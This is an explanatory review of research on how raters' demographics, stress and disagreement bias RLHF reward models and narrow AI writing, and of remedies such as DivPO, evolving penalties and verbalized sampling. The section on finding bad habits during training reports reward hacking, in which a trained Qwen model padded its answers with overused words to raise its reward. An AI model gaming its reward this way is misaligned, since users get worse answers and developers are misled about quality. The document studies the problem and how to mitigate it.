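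Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters by repeatedly drawing small groups from their American and British samples, letting each group pick the model it rated highest, and measuring how well that model suited everyone else. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people did slightly better than representative groups for the population as a whole but worse for people who weren't white. Even the most popular model was the Americans' favorite in only 45 per cent of the sets of answers that included it.

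PRISM therefore gives good evidence that the choice of raters affects which model ranks highest, but not that groups prefer different wording. Everyone took part in English, and the models differed in content as well as style. The few features of form that the researchers tested, including length, lists, line breaks and refusals, explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey that covered four more languages. It surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests. For most requests, three of the answers differed along one of two dimensions that political scientists use to compare cultures: traditional and religious versus secular values, or an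 emphasis on security versus self-expression. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced answers, with many people leaning in each direction. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41 per cent of the American participants scored within the models' range. The models leaned the same way but less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

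The method makes people look more varied and models more uniform than they are. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 requests, so if the two dimensions had equal shares, a person's score on either one was based on at most about seven choices. If people with no leaning chose at random, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, and roughly a third of them would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. The models answered every request, so their averages contain less of this noise. Noise can't explain why the models all leaned the same way while people were centered on the balanced answers.

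The survey concerns values, but values and wording overlap. The researchers give the example of a user struggling with a loss, who might want to hear about the support of faith or might prefer secular comfort. One rater may find a religious phrase intrusive, while another may expect any considerate person to say it.

### How one group's norm enters the reward

A standard reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer but not who the rater was. When groups disagree about what sounds normal, its scores therefore move toward the judgments of the group that supplied more of the ratings, and hiring more raters in the same proportions doesn't change that.

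A reward model could partly avoid this problem by learning to reward African American Language (AAL) in reply to AAL and standard English otherwise, but it would need preference pairs in which raters made those choices. The scores in Mire and colleagues' experiment suggest that the 17 reward models they tested hadn't learned to do this.

Raters can't teach a preference for answers they never see. If both answers in a pair are in WME, the rater's choice shows nothing about which dialect they prefer, even if they speak AAL. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found the same problem with values. When they generated four answers to a request independently, at least one was traditional only 15 per cent of the time, and at least one emphasized security in 30 per cent of cases, averaged across models.

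They then trained two Llama models on the choices of a GPT-4o judge, which simulated a perfectly consistent group of raters by always choosing the answer closer to a given value. When the answers were generated independently, even by 21 different models, the Llama models expressed the value about as strongly as before. Recruiting raters from a neglected group may therefore change little if the answers they compare are alike.

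Screening raters for agreement with the researchers could narrow the pool further. Suppose a candidate agrees with the researchers on 78 per cent of ordinary test questions, but in one question in ten the answers differ in how formal or regional they sound, and there the candidate has the opposite taste and agrees only 22 per cent of the time. Overall agreement is then 0.9 × 78 + 0.1 × 22, or 72.4 per cent. With a pass mark of 75 per cent, as in the InstructGPT project, this candidate would probably fail.

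This would happen only if the test included such questions. Otherwise, people with different tastes in dialect would pass as often as anyone else. Screening also removes careless raters, whose choices would make any group's preferences harder to learn. To find out how much dissent its screening removes, a developer could check whether rejected candidates disagree with the researchers at random or agree with each other.

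Raters don't necessarily speak the variety of English they reward. Lodoen and Orchard, drawing on another study, report that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. Many of them may have been judging English that differed from their own. They might have favored expressions from their own variety, as the popular explanation for "delve" assumes, or followed the researchers' idea of good English because their jobs depended on it. The nationality figures don't show which they did.

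Lodoen and Orchard argue that users take the resulting style for correct English because a chatbot's text seems to have no author whose background they could question. They worry that students in particular may adopt a voice that isn't theirs. Their argument is theoretical, without measurements of users. But if people do begin to write like assistants, the norm could spread, because future raters may find other styles more unusual than raters do now.

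### Could strain change what raters prefer?

The same rater might also judge differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under sustained stress come to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, validate the user's feelings unconditionally and delay practical advice. The stress might come from distressing conversations in the rating task or from other work, such as moderating violent content for the same contractor.

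This is a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk didn't study any raters, and they acknowledge that most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation. They show what would follow if they were right. Let $p_0$ be the chance that an unstressed rater chooses an answer, $f$ the share of ratings made under stress, and $\delta$ the change that stress causes in that chance. The average chance is then

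$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

If stress affects 20 per cent of ratings and raises the chance of choosing a comforting answer by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53:47. This adds 0.12 to the comforting answer's score relative to its rival. With β at 0.1, the shift multiplies the ideal trained model's odds of giving the comforting answer by about 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the 20 per cent and 15 points for illustration, so the result shows only that a modest effect could matter.

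Ordinary quality checks might miss such a shift, because raters who work under the same conditions could all change in the same direction and still agree with each other. Shared conditions would also make a dataset less informative. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their ratings within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much independent information as 48 unrelated raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters.

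Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters should prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires companies' records of what each rater saw and when. The other four predictions concern trained models. One is that strain on raters should make a model's answers more validating after prompts about grief or loneliness but not after factual questions.

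Their proposed audit would give models 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral, and measure features such as how early validation appears and how often it gives way to advice. They plan a pilot on three versions of Tülu 3, but it can test only whether the measurements work. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for new answers in that model's training, so a change after preference training would not be direct evidence about tired or distressed people.

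The hypothesis is about emotional tone, not unusual wording. Strain could plausibly affect how raters judge wording too, since a tired rater may have less patience for hard-to-read sentences. A simple experiment could test both ideas by showing the same raters comparable preference pairs at the beginning and end of a shift, in random order, and checking whether their choices move toward more comforting or more predictable answers.

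## Do readers agree about original writing?

Readers with the same language and background can still disagree about original writing. In one large study, general readers barely agreed on which of two literary passages was better, while trained writers agreed more often and disliked much of the AI prose that general readers preferred. Professional writers called few statistically rare phrases creative, so they don't value unusual wording for its own sake. RLHF turns such judgments into one score per answer, which hides how much readers disagreed and how strongly they felt.

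### What pooling loses

Suppose 40 per cent of readers love an odd story and 60 per cent slightly prefer a plain one. Pairwise votes record a 60:40 win for the plain story, just as they would if the 60 per cent hated the odd one. If switching from the plain story to the odd one would give each reader who loves it 10 points of satisfaction and take 1 point from each of the others, readers would gain 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points on average. But as in the earlier 60:40 example, an ideal model trained at β = 0.1 would write the plain story 98 per cent of the time.

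Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as a rater's own taste. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users but badly hurts the few who need the money.

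They prove that a reward model trained on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ chosen over } b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of answers in it. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating an answer drawn at random from the set. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

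With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same winner as a majority vote, but a third answer can change the result. Suppose raters also see a weak imitation of the odd story. Everyone prefers the odd story to the imitation, but the 40 per cent who love odd writing prefer the imitation to the plain story. The table shows how often each story wins. It leaves out comparisons of a story with itself, which add the same amount to every count.

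| Story | Against the plain story | Against the odd story | Against the imitation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Odd | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Imitation | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model now ranks the odd story first, although the plain story still beats both of the others head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. Here it helps the minority, because they rank the imitation between the two stories, which reveals some of the strength of their preference. If the third story were instead a weaker version of the plain one, and the 60 per cent preferred even that to the odd story, the plain story would average 80 per cent and the odd one 40 per cent. So an odd story's score depends on the other answers that raters see, and language models mostly produce plain ones.

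Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals an answer's average percentile in the readers' own rankings. How much a reader likes a story therefore matters only if it moves the story above other answers, and a reader who already ranks it first can't raise its score by liking it more. They prove that even with unlimited data, readers' choices alone aren't always enough to identify the answer that would satisfy readers most on average. But they warn that giving strong feelings their full weight could be dangerous, since it would favor people with extreme preferences.

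Pooling does less harm when readers' reactions vary by the same amount for every answer. The reward model then ranks answers by average satisfaction, given some mild assumptions about the variation. Original writing probably breaks this condition if it divides readers more than plain writing does.

### Twenty-five ratings for every answer

Most preference datasets have too few ratings per pair to show whether readers disagree about which answer is better. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each answer or pair of answers. People scored 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as requests for advertisements and mottos, on a scale from 1 to 5. Others compared ten pairs of answers to each request and could rate one answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as similar. The 31,250 ratings came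 from 2,296 native English speakers, most of them American, British or Canadian.

Raters often disagreed about which answer was better, and for some pairs their votes split almost evenly across all the options. Differences in what people asked might explain disagreement in PRISM, but they can't explain it here because everyone judged the same text.

The researchers then compared the average ratings of the 750 individual answers with the scores of six reward models. The average correlation was 0.33, ranging from 0.08 for the worst reward model to 0.46 for the best. Jiang and colleagues report that the correlation drops substantially where raters disagree, and that this holds for several ways of measuring disagreement. Their own figures are less consistent:

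| Measure of disagreement | All 750 answers | 120 most disputed | 60 most disputed | 30 most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the ratings (entropy) | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Chance that two raters differ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| Share of raters outside the largest group | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

On the last measure, the reward models do as well on disputed answers as on the rest. The figures for 30 answers also have a large margin of error, about ±0.36.

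The drop in the first two rows is also hard to interpret, because a reward model would show a lower correlation on disputed answers even if it scored them as well as any others. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly from 1 to 5, the average is 3, so the most disputed answers tend to have similar averages. This leaves little variation for a reward model to predict. The data is good evidence that people disagree about open-ended answers, but weak evidence that reward models score the disputed ones less accurately.

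The study is also relevant to typicality bias. The researchers measured how predictable each answer was to 56 language models. More predictable answers tended to receive higher average ratings, with a correlation of 0.36, slightly above the figure for the reward models. For the 60 most disputed answers, the correlation between predictability and average human rating was only between −0.03 and 0.18, depending on the measure of disagreement. People may share a preference for predictable text only when they agree about an answer's quality, but the correlation would also be lower if the disputed answers had similar average ratings. The researchers didn't adjust for correctness or for differences between requests, and most of the 56 models were trained assistants, not base models.

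The study takes its title from another finding, that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the answers had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8 (where 1 means identical) in 79 per cent of cases. Jiang and colleagues also report that the metaphors 25 models wrote for time formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

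Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. They collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5 per cent of them, followed by many rarer images, with the weaver fourth. They also found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers with different ideas exceed the 0.8 similarity threshold just because both answer the same request. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so the shared request does not explain all the similarity. Neither study measured how similar people's own answers would be.

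This criticism doesn't concern the human ratings, but it shows how often raters would be unable to vote against an overused image because both options include it. If 80.5 per cent of metaphors include a river, this would happen with about 65 per cent of pairs drawn at random.

### Trained writers and general readers

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported in 2024 that people without expertise in poetry rated AI poems more favorably than poems by well-known poets. They suggested that the AI poems were easier to understand. Their study didn't test whether experts would judge the same poems differently.

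*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) directly compared the judgments of general readers and readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual graduate degree in creative writing. Twenty-eight MFA-trained writers wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. Readers then compared a human passage with an AI one, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written and the one that was closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgments.

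The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors and repeated the comparison. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Better writing | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General | Better writing | 57% | 70% |
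| General | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages in the third column are converted from the paper's odds ratios. Each ratio divides the odds that readers choose an AI passage by the odds that they choose a human one, so it equals the square of the ordinary odds of an AI win. The paper's own percentages for the fine-tuned model fit this conversion. The MFA-trained readers initially chose the human passage about 2.5 to 2.8 times as often as the AI one, although Chakrabarty and colleagues describe this preference as six- to eightfold.

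The difference between the groups is still large. A reward model trained on the general readers' choices would have learned to score prompted AI prose above the trained writers' prose, and one trained on the MFA-trained readers' choices would have learned the opposite. Raters hired to judge an assistant's answers are probably more like the general readers, although Bai and colleagues chose their raters partly for their writing.

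General readers also disagreed with each other much more than MFA-trained readers did. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 for MFA-trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, these values mean that two MFA-trained readers agreed about 70 per cent of the time and two general readers about 54 per cent.

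Readers can therefore split nearly evenly for very different reasons. MFA-trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage as better written 58 per cent of the time, and they mostly agreed about which AI passages were better than the human ones (kappa = 0.67). General readers chose prompted AI passages 57 per cent of the time but hardly agreed about any particular pair. Some of them may have had firm but different tastes, and others may have been guessing. Only repeated judgments by the same readers could distinguish the two.

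The MFA-trained readers seem to have disliked the standard AI style. The more confidently a detection program classified a prompted passage as AI-generated, the less often they chose it, a link that was much weaker among general readers. The program identified 97 per cent of prompted AI passages but only 3 per cent of fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that readers' preferences reversed because fine-tuning removed quirks such as clichés. But the features of style they measured accounted for only 16.4 per cent of the link between detection and preference among the MFA-trained readers.

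Trained writers and general readers disagreed about prompted AI prose, but both preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the human passages, general readers by a wider margin. This counts against the idea that the trained writers simply recognized and rejected any machine-written text. It doesn't show that they wanted originality, because the task was to imitate an existing author, and a passage in Rushdie's style may be unusual for a chatbot but typical of Rushdie.

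### Do experts find rare phrases creative?

Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge individual phrases. The phrases came from 50 passages of fiction in *The New Yorker* and 50 passages that two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote from summaries of the same fiction. The writers said whether each highlighted phrase made sense alone, fitted the context, and was novel, meaning unusual, surprising or otherwise original. The researchers counted a phrase as creative if it met all three conditions. With a small extra set of passages from newer models, they collected 8,618 judgments of 2,783 phrases.

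Researchers measured each phrase's rarity by checking how predictable its words were from the trillions of words in the OLMo models' training data. A phrase one standard deviation rarer than another had about twice the odds of being judged creative (an odds ratio of 1.96). But writers found phrases in the rarest quarter creative in only about 9 per cent of judgments, and a quarter of the phrases judged creative were more common than average. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for its vivid metaphor, although its wording is fairly predictable.

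The 91 per cent figure makes rarity look less useful than it is. Writers called 9 per cent of rare phrases novel, compared with only 7 per cent of phrases overall. They also had to explain why each phrase they marked was novel, which may have discouraged them from marking more.

Writers rated 92 per cent of all phrases as fitting their context, so they must have found many rare phrases acceptable but not original. An unusual name or a very specific detail can make a phrase rare without making it interesting. Writers said that only 5 per cent of the phrases they called novel didn't fit the context. This suggests that experts approve of unusual wording only when it works, and may not consider a failed attempt novel.

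Whether rare phrases fitted their context as well as common ones also depended on who wrote them. In the human passages, they did. In OLMo-2's passages, each standard deviation increase in rarity lowered the odds that a phrase fitted by about 38 per cent, and in OLMo's by about 16 per cent. This supports an alternative explanation for typicality bias, that raters often mark down improbable text from models because it contains poor word choices.

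Newer models may have the same problem. In the extra set, the writers objected to GPT-5's description of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs". The odds of being judged creative were about half as high for phrases by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 as for human phrases. But each model contributed only five passages, and the study found no clear link between rarity and fit for either model.

The writers agreed only loosely about which phrases were novel. Saakyan and colleagues report agreement of 0.78, using a version of kappa that assumes people would agree half the time by chance. But two writers who each marked 7 per cent of phrases as novel at random would agree about 87 per cent of the time, because both would leave most phrases unmarked, and this would give a value of 0.74. The researchers chose this version because ordinary measures can be misleadingly low when a label is rare, but it makes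 the writers' agreement look much stronger than it was. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, MFA-trained readers agreed fairly well about whole passages, so experts may agree more on which passage is better than on which phrases make it better.

Saakyan and colleagues also compared expert and public taste. They had GPT-5 count the novel and ill-fitting phrases in pairs of passages, then checked whether the counts predicted which passage people had preferred. Three expert writers tended to prefer passages with more novel phrases (an odds ratio of 1.88). Voters on Chatbot Arena did too, but less clearly (1.24). Unlike the experts, the voters also tended to reject passages with more ill-fitting phrases.

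The result probably doesn't mean that experts care less than the public about phrases that don't fit, which would be surprising. GPT-5 was poor at finding the phrases that writers had marked as ill-fitting. The experts also compared human passages with AI ones, while the public compared two AI passages, so novel phrases could have predicted the experts' choices partly because they were a sign of human authorship. The difference between 1.88 and 1.24 is also small enough to be due to chance.

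### Can reward models predict tastes in fiction?

Two benchmarks from 2025 give very different impressions of how well reward models predict people's preferences in creative writing. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) collected people's preferences between stories on Reddit, with 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The best general-purpose AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched people's preferences on 73 per cent of the test pairs, and reward models trained on the Reddit pairs reached 78 per cent.

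*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which tries to remove objective differences in quality so that only taste remains. Standard reward models, which output a score directly, predicted 52.7 per cent of the preferences, barely better than guessing. Reward models that first write out their reasoning predicted 81.8 per cent. Across genres, individual models scored from 18.2 to 92 per cent. The lowest score is far worse than guessing and means that, in that genre, the model usually preferred the writing people had rejected.

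*Beyond Correctness* concludes that reward models need to reason to judge subjective quality. *LitBench* casts doubt on this, because both kinds of reward model reached 78 per cent on its benchmark after training on the same sort of stories. The standard models may therefore have failed on WritingPreferenceBench because of what they had learned to judge, such as correctness, and not because of their design. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to settle this. For example, LitBench's Reddit pairs may include obvious differences in quality that WritingPreferenceBench removes.

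A reward model can also learn something about originality from experts. Tuhin Chakrabarty and other colleagues trained one to prefer professional writers' edited versions of AI text to the originals. Saakyan and colleagues, including Chakrabarty, later tested this model. Passages with higher scores contained more phrases that the 26 writers judged creative, with an odds ratio of 1.30.

A reward model can score highly on a benchmark and still fail to satisfy readers who disagree. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, two general readers agreed only 54 per cent of the time. At that rate, even perfectly predicting the majority's choice would match an individual reader's choice at most 64 per cent of the time. A model can reach 78 or 82 per cent only on pairs where readers agree more often, or where the benchmark has combined many readers' choices into one. For writing that divides readers,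 a better reward model would predict the majority's choice more accurately, but if 40 per cent of readers loved an odd story, they would still get the plain one that the majority preferred.

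## What reduces these biases, and what does it cost?

Developers can make a model's answers more varied with a small measured loss of quality. The true loss is uncertain because most of the quality scores came from reward models and AI judges, which have their own biases. Developers can also suppress particular habits that a reward model encourages, but other habits sometimes replace them.

A remedy can change the ratings, the reward model, the training of the language model or the prompt. Changing the ratings is closest to the source of the problem, but the studies discussed here provide the least evidence for this approach. Changing the prompt takes little effort and does not change the model.

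### Changing how people rate answers

Recording ties would stop training from treating indifference as a preference. Suppose 30 of 100 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B and 50 can't choose. Dropping the ties, as Ouyang and colleagues did, leaves a 60:40 split. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives 55:45. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the ideal model trained at β = 0.1 would favor A by about 7 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. Recording how strongly raters prefer an answer would help for the same reason, but only if developers use that information in training, which Bai and colleagues largely didn't.

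Asking more people to rate each pair reduces noise, but it can make a shared taste look stronger than it is. If each rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing A and the majority vote of 25 raters is used as the label, A wins about 85 per cent of the time. The score gap that a reward model learns then grows from 0.405 to 1.7. Training on the share of votes instead would avoid this and show which pairs divide people, but collecting 25 ratings per pair costs 25 times as much as collecting one.

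Instructions are cheaper to change. Raters can easily be told to ignore length or formatting, but they may not notice that familiar wording is slightly easier for them to read, so telling them to ignore it might do little. None of the studies discussed here trained models on ratings collected both with and without clearer instructions, extra raters or recorded ties.

Raters need to see several outputs together to catch repetition, and people seem able to judge it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked 30 people per task to rate how similar pairs of outputs were. Agreement was high for stories (0.87) and jokes (0.86) but lower for poems (0.54).

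*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) describes a version of DPO that compares a chosen group of answers with a rejected group, instead of comparing two single answers. It reports that a Llama 3 model trained this way wrote better fiction than one trained with ordinary DPO. This supports the training method, but it doesn't show that people can judge groups of stories well. Reading ten stories for one judgment would also take raters far longer than reading two.

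Developers can also change what raters compare. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) proposes generating many answers to a prompt, selecting a few that are good and different from each other, and paying for ratings of only those. The aim is to save money, but showing raters more varied answers would also help, because they can't teach a preference for answers they never see. It won't help if the model never writes an unusual answer worth selecting.

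### Correcting the reward model

The simplest way to correct for length bias is to balance the training pairs so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones, but Singhal and colleagues found that this wasn't enough.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead add training pairs in which the rejected answer always has the unwanted feature. They take a preference pair in which neither answer has the feature and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They fine-tune the reward model on these pairs, mixed with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to limit side effects. The table shows the change in how often the reward models disagreed with the majority of people.

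| Feature | Change in disagreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List-like structure | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The two increases follow from the design of the method. People favored lists about as much as the reward models did, so training on pairs in which lists always lose made the models score lists lower than people would. A developer would need to measure people's preferences first and correct only the features that the reward model overvalues. Flattery may be an exception, since developers might want to reward it less than people do.

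Correcting a reward model to give jargon lower scores might also lower its scores for fresh wording, because both can be improbable. "Hemodynamic homeostasis", for example, is an improbable phrase in an answer about exercise. Scoring the same plain and original sentences before and after the correction would test this. Bharadwaj and colleagues evaluated the reward models themselves, so their results don't show how much the correction would improve a language model's writing.

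### Finding bad habits during training

Developers can write corrections in advance only for habits they already know about. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, search for new ones while the language model trains. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers to 16 prompts, along with their reward-model scores. It looks for flaws that the higher-scoring answers share, and adds at most one to a list of penalties. A smaller model checks every training answer against the list, and each match reduces the reward:

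$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times n_t(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n_t$ is the number of current penalties that apply to the answer. A penalty leaves the list when no answer in a training step triggers it.

The larger model can detect repetition that a rater would miss, because it processes answers to many prompts together. It can add a penalty for a flaw only if it finds that flaw in answers to at least two prompts.

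Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on counseling, using a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and on fiction, using one trained on LitBench's Reddit data. Without penalties, the reward kept rising while scores on separate benchmarks rose and then fell. This is a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving its answers.

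The penalties raised the final counseling score from 3.37 to 3.80 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the final fiction score from 54.8 to 60.5 out of 100. They also raised the best scores reached during training, from 3.69 to 3.92 for counseling and from 58.9 to 62.1 for fiction.

Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. Almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to tracing an overused word from human ratings to a trained model. But it doesn't show whether the psychologists favored replies that began with "Okay" or the reward model wrongly scored those replies higher.

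AI judges supplied all the benchmark scores. One model both wrote the penalties and judged the results, although two other judges also rated the penalized counseling model higher. About half of its advantage came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which covers natural language and the absence of repeated phrases and is close to what the penalties target. Scores on the other four also improved.

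The method requires an extra check of every answer in training. The checking model evaluates each reply separately, so it penalizes a harmless "Okay" as heavily as an overused one. The method can make a phrase less common but can't target a normal rate of use.

### Rewarding answers that are rare but good

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change how developers choose the two answers in a preference pair. Their method, DivPO, starts by having the model write many answers to a prompt and the reward model score them. Suppose four of the answers have these made-up values:

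| Answer | Reward-model score | Probability under the language model |
|---|---|---|
| A: good but familiar | 10 | 1 in 5 |
| B: good and unusual | 8 | 1 in 500 |
| C: bad and familiar | 2 | 1 in 10 |
| D: nonsense | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

Ordinary DPO, as the researchers ran it for comparison, would choose the highest-scoring answer, A, and reject the lowest-scoring one, D. With DivPO at a setting of 30 per cent, the chosen answer must fall in the top 30 per cent of the range of scores (7 or above), and the rejected answer in the bottom 30 per cent (3 or below). DivPO chooses the rarest answer in the top group, B, and rejects the most common one in the bottom group, C. The rest of the training is the same as in DPO.

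D is the rarest answer, but its score is too low for it to be chosen. It is also no longer the rejected answer, because C is more common, so this pair doesn't teach the model to avoid nonsense. In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues added pairs of valid and invalid outputs to limit the loss of quality.

The cut-off depends on the reward model's accuracy, so choosing the oddest high-scoring answer can pick out answers that the reward model has overrated. For example, when the researchers asked for exactly five words, their reward model didn't penalize answers with the wrong number of words, so they had to set those scores to zero during evaluation.

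They first asked models to invent a person's first name, birthplace and job. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. The researchers measured diversity by dividing the number of different names, birthplaces and jobs by the number of valid outputs. The average was 24 per cent for the original model, 8.5 per cent after DPO with pairs generated during training, and 54 per cent after DivPO with pairs generated the same way. The paper describes DivPO's outputs as 45.6 per cent more diverse than DPO's, but 45.6 is the difference in percentage points. DivPO's average is more than six times DPO's, and the two models had about the same reward-model score.

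In another experiment, models generated lists of five keywords for a story. DivPO increased the diversity of these lists by 74.6 per cent over DPO while lowering their quality by 6.4 per cent. When the original Llama model turned the keywords into short stories, those from the same DivPO setting had 15 per cent more distinct words than those from DPO and a reward-model score about 2 per cent lower. The reward model that scored quality had also helped select the training pairs, so people might judge the loss of quality differently.

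Words that a model rarely uses can still be stale to a reader. For a story called "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model used "witness" 11 times and "global" 10 times. DivPO nearly doubled the number of different words, but its words included "enigmatic", "ethereal" and "luminous".

In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) use a related idea with DPO and ORPO, another preference-training method. They take into account how much each training example differs from other answers to the same prompt. They measure these differences by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*.

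Later methods differ in how they combine quality and diversity. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that multiplies the two, so a mediocre but unusual answer can score higher than a good but familiar one. For example, an answer with quality 0.3 and diversity 0.9 scores 0.27, while one with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.2 scores 0.18.

Rewarding difference alone would encourage irrelevant or padded answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) therefore gives no diversity reward to answers below a quality threshold, which varies by prompt. Above the threshold, an answer earns more the further its meaning is from the most similar answer in its group. The method also penalizes irrelevance and padding directly.

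*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) teaches a model to mark passages where it should write more freely, like a base model. Human raters found its stories more creative than the ordinary trained model's in 70.3 per cent of cases. This is better evidence of creativity than an automatic score, though people may still prefer to read the less creative story. The model's more varied output also made it a better starting point for reinforcement learning on maths, raising its score on one benchmark by about 5 percentage points.

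The narrowing caused by SFT needs a different remedy, such as the notes that Springer and colleagues added to training. The notes hardly changed average accuracy on standard tests (62.3 per cent, against 62.4 per cent for ordinary SFT). But a one-billion-parameter model gained only about 40 per cent as much variety when the notes were left out of pretraining, so developers would need to pretrain a new model to get the full benefit.

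### Asking for several answers at once

Users can get more variety without retraining the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. The user can also ask only for answers with probabilities below 0.10. The researchers argue that a model's most likely response to a request for a distribution of jokes contains a range of them, whereas its most likely response to a request for one joke is a particular joke.

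In one example, the task was to write stories beginning "Without a goodbye". Asked directly, the model wrote three about a woman called Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, it wrote about a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing.

The October 2025 version of *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct requests produce. It also compares the method with a plain request for five answers, which shows how much asking for probabilities adds. The table gives an automatic measure of differences in meaning, then people's ratings, from 1 to 4, of how different the outputs were.

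| Task and measure | One answer | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, people | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, people | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, people | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for five answers produced 59 to 89 per cent of the total gain on the automatic measure. People saw a similar pattern for jokes, but for stories they noticed almost no difference until the model also gave probabilities. The probabilities may therefore matter more for longer writing than the automatic scores suggest.

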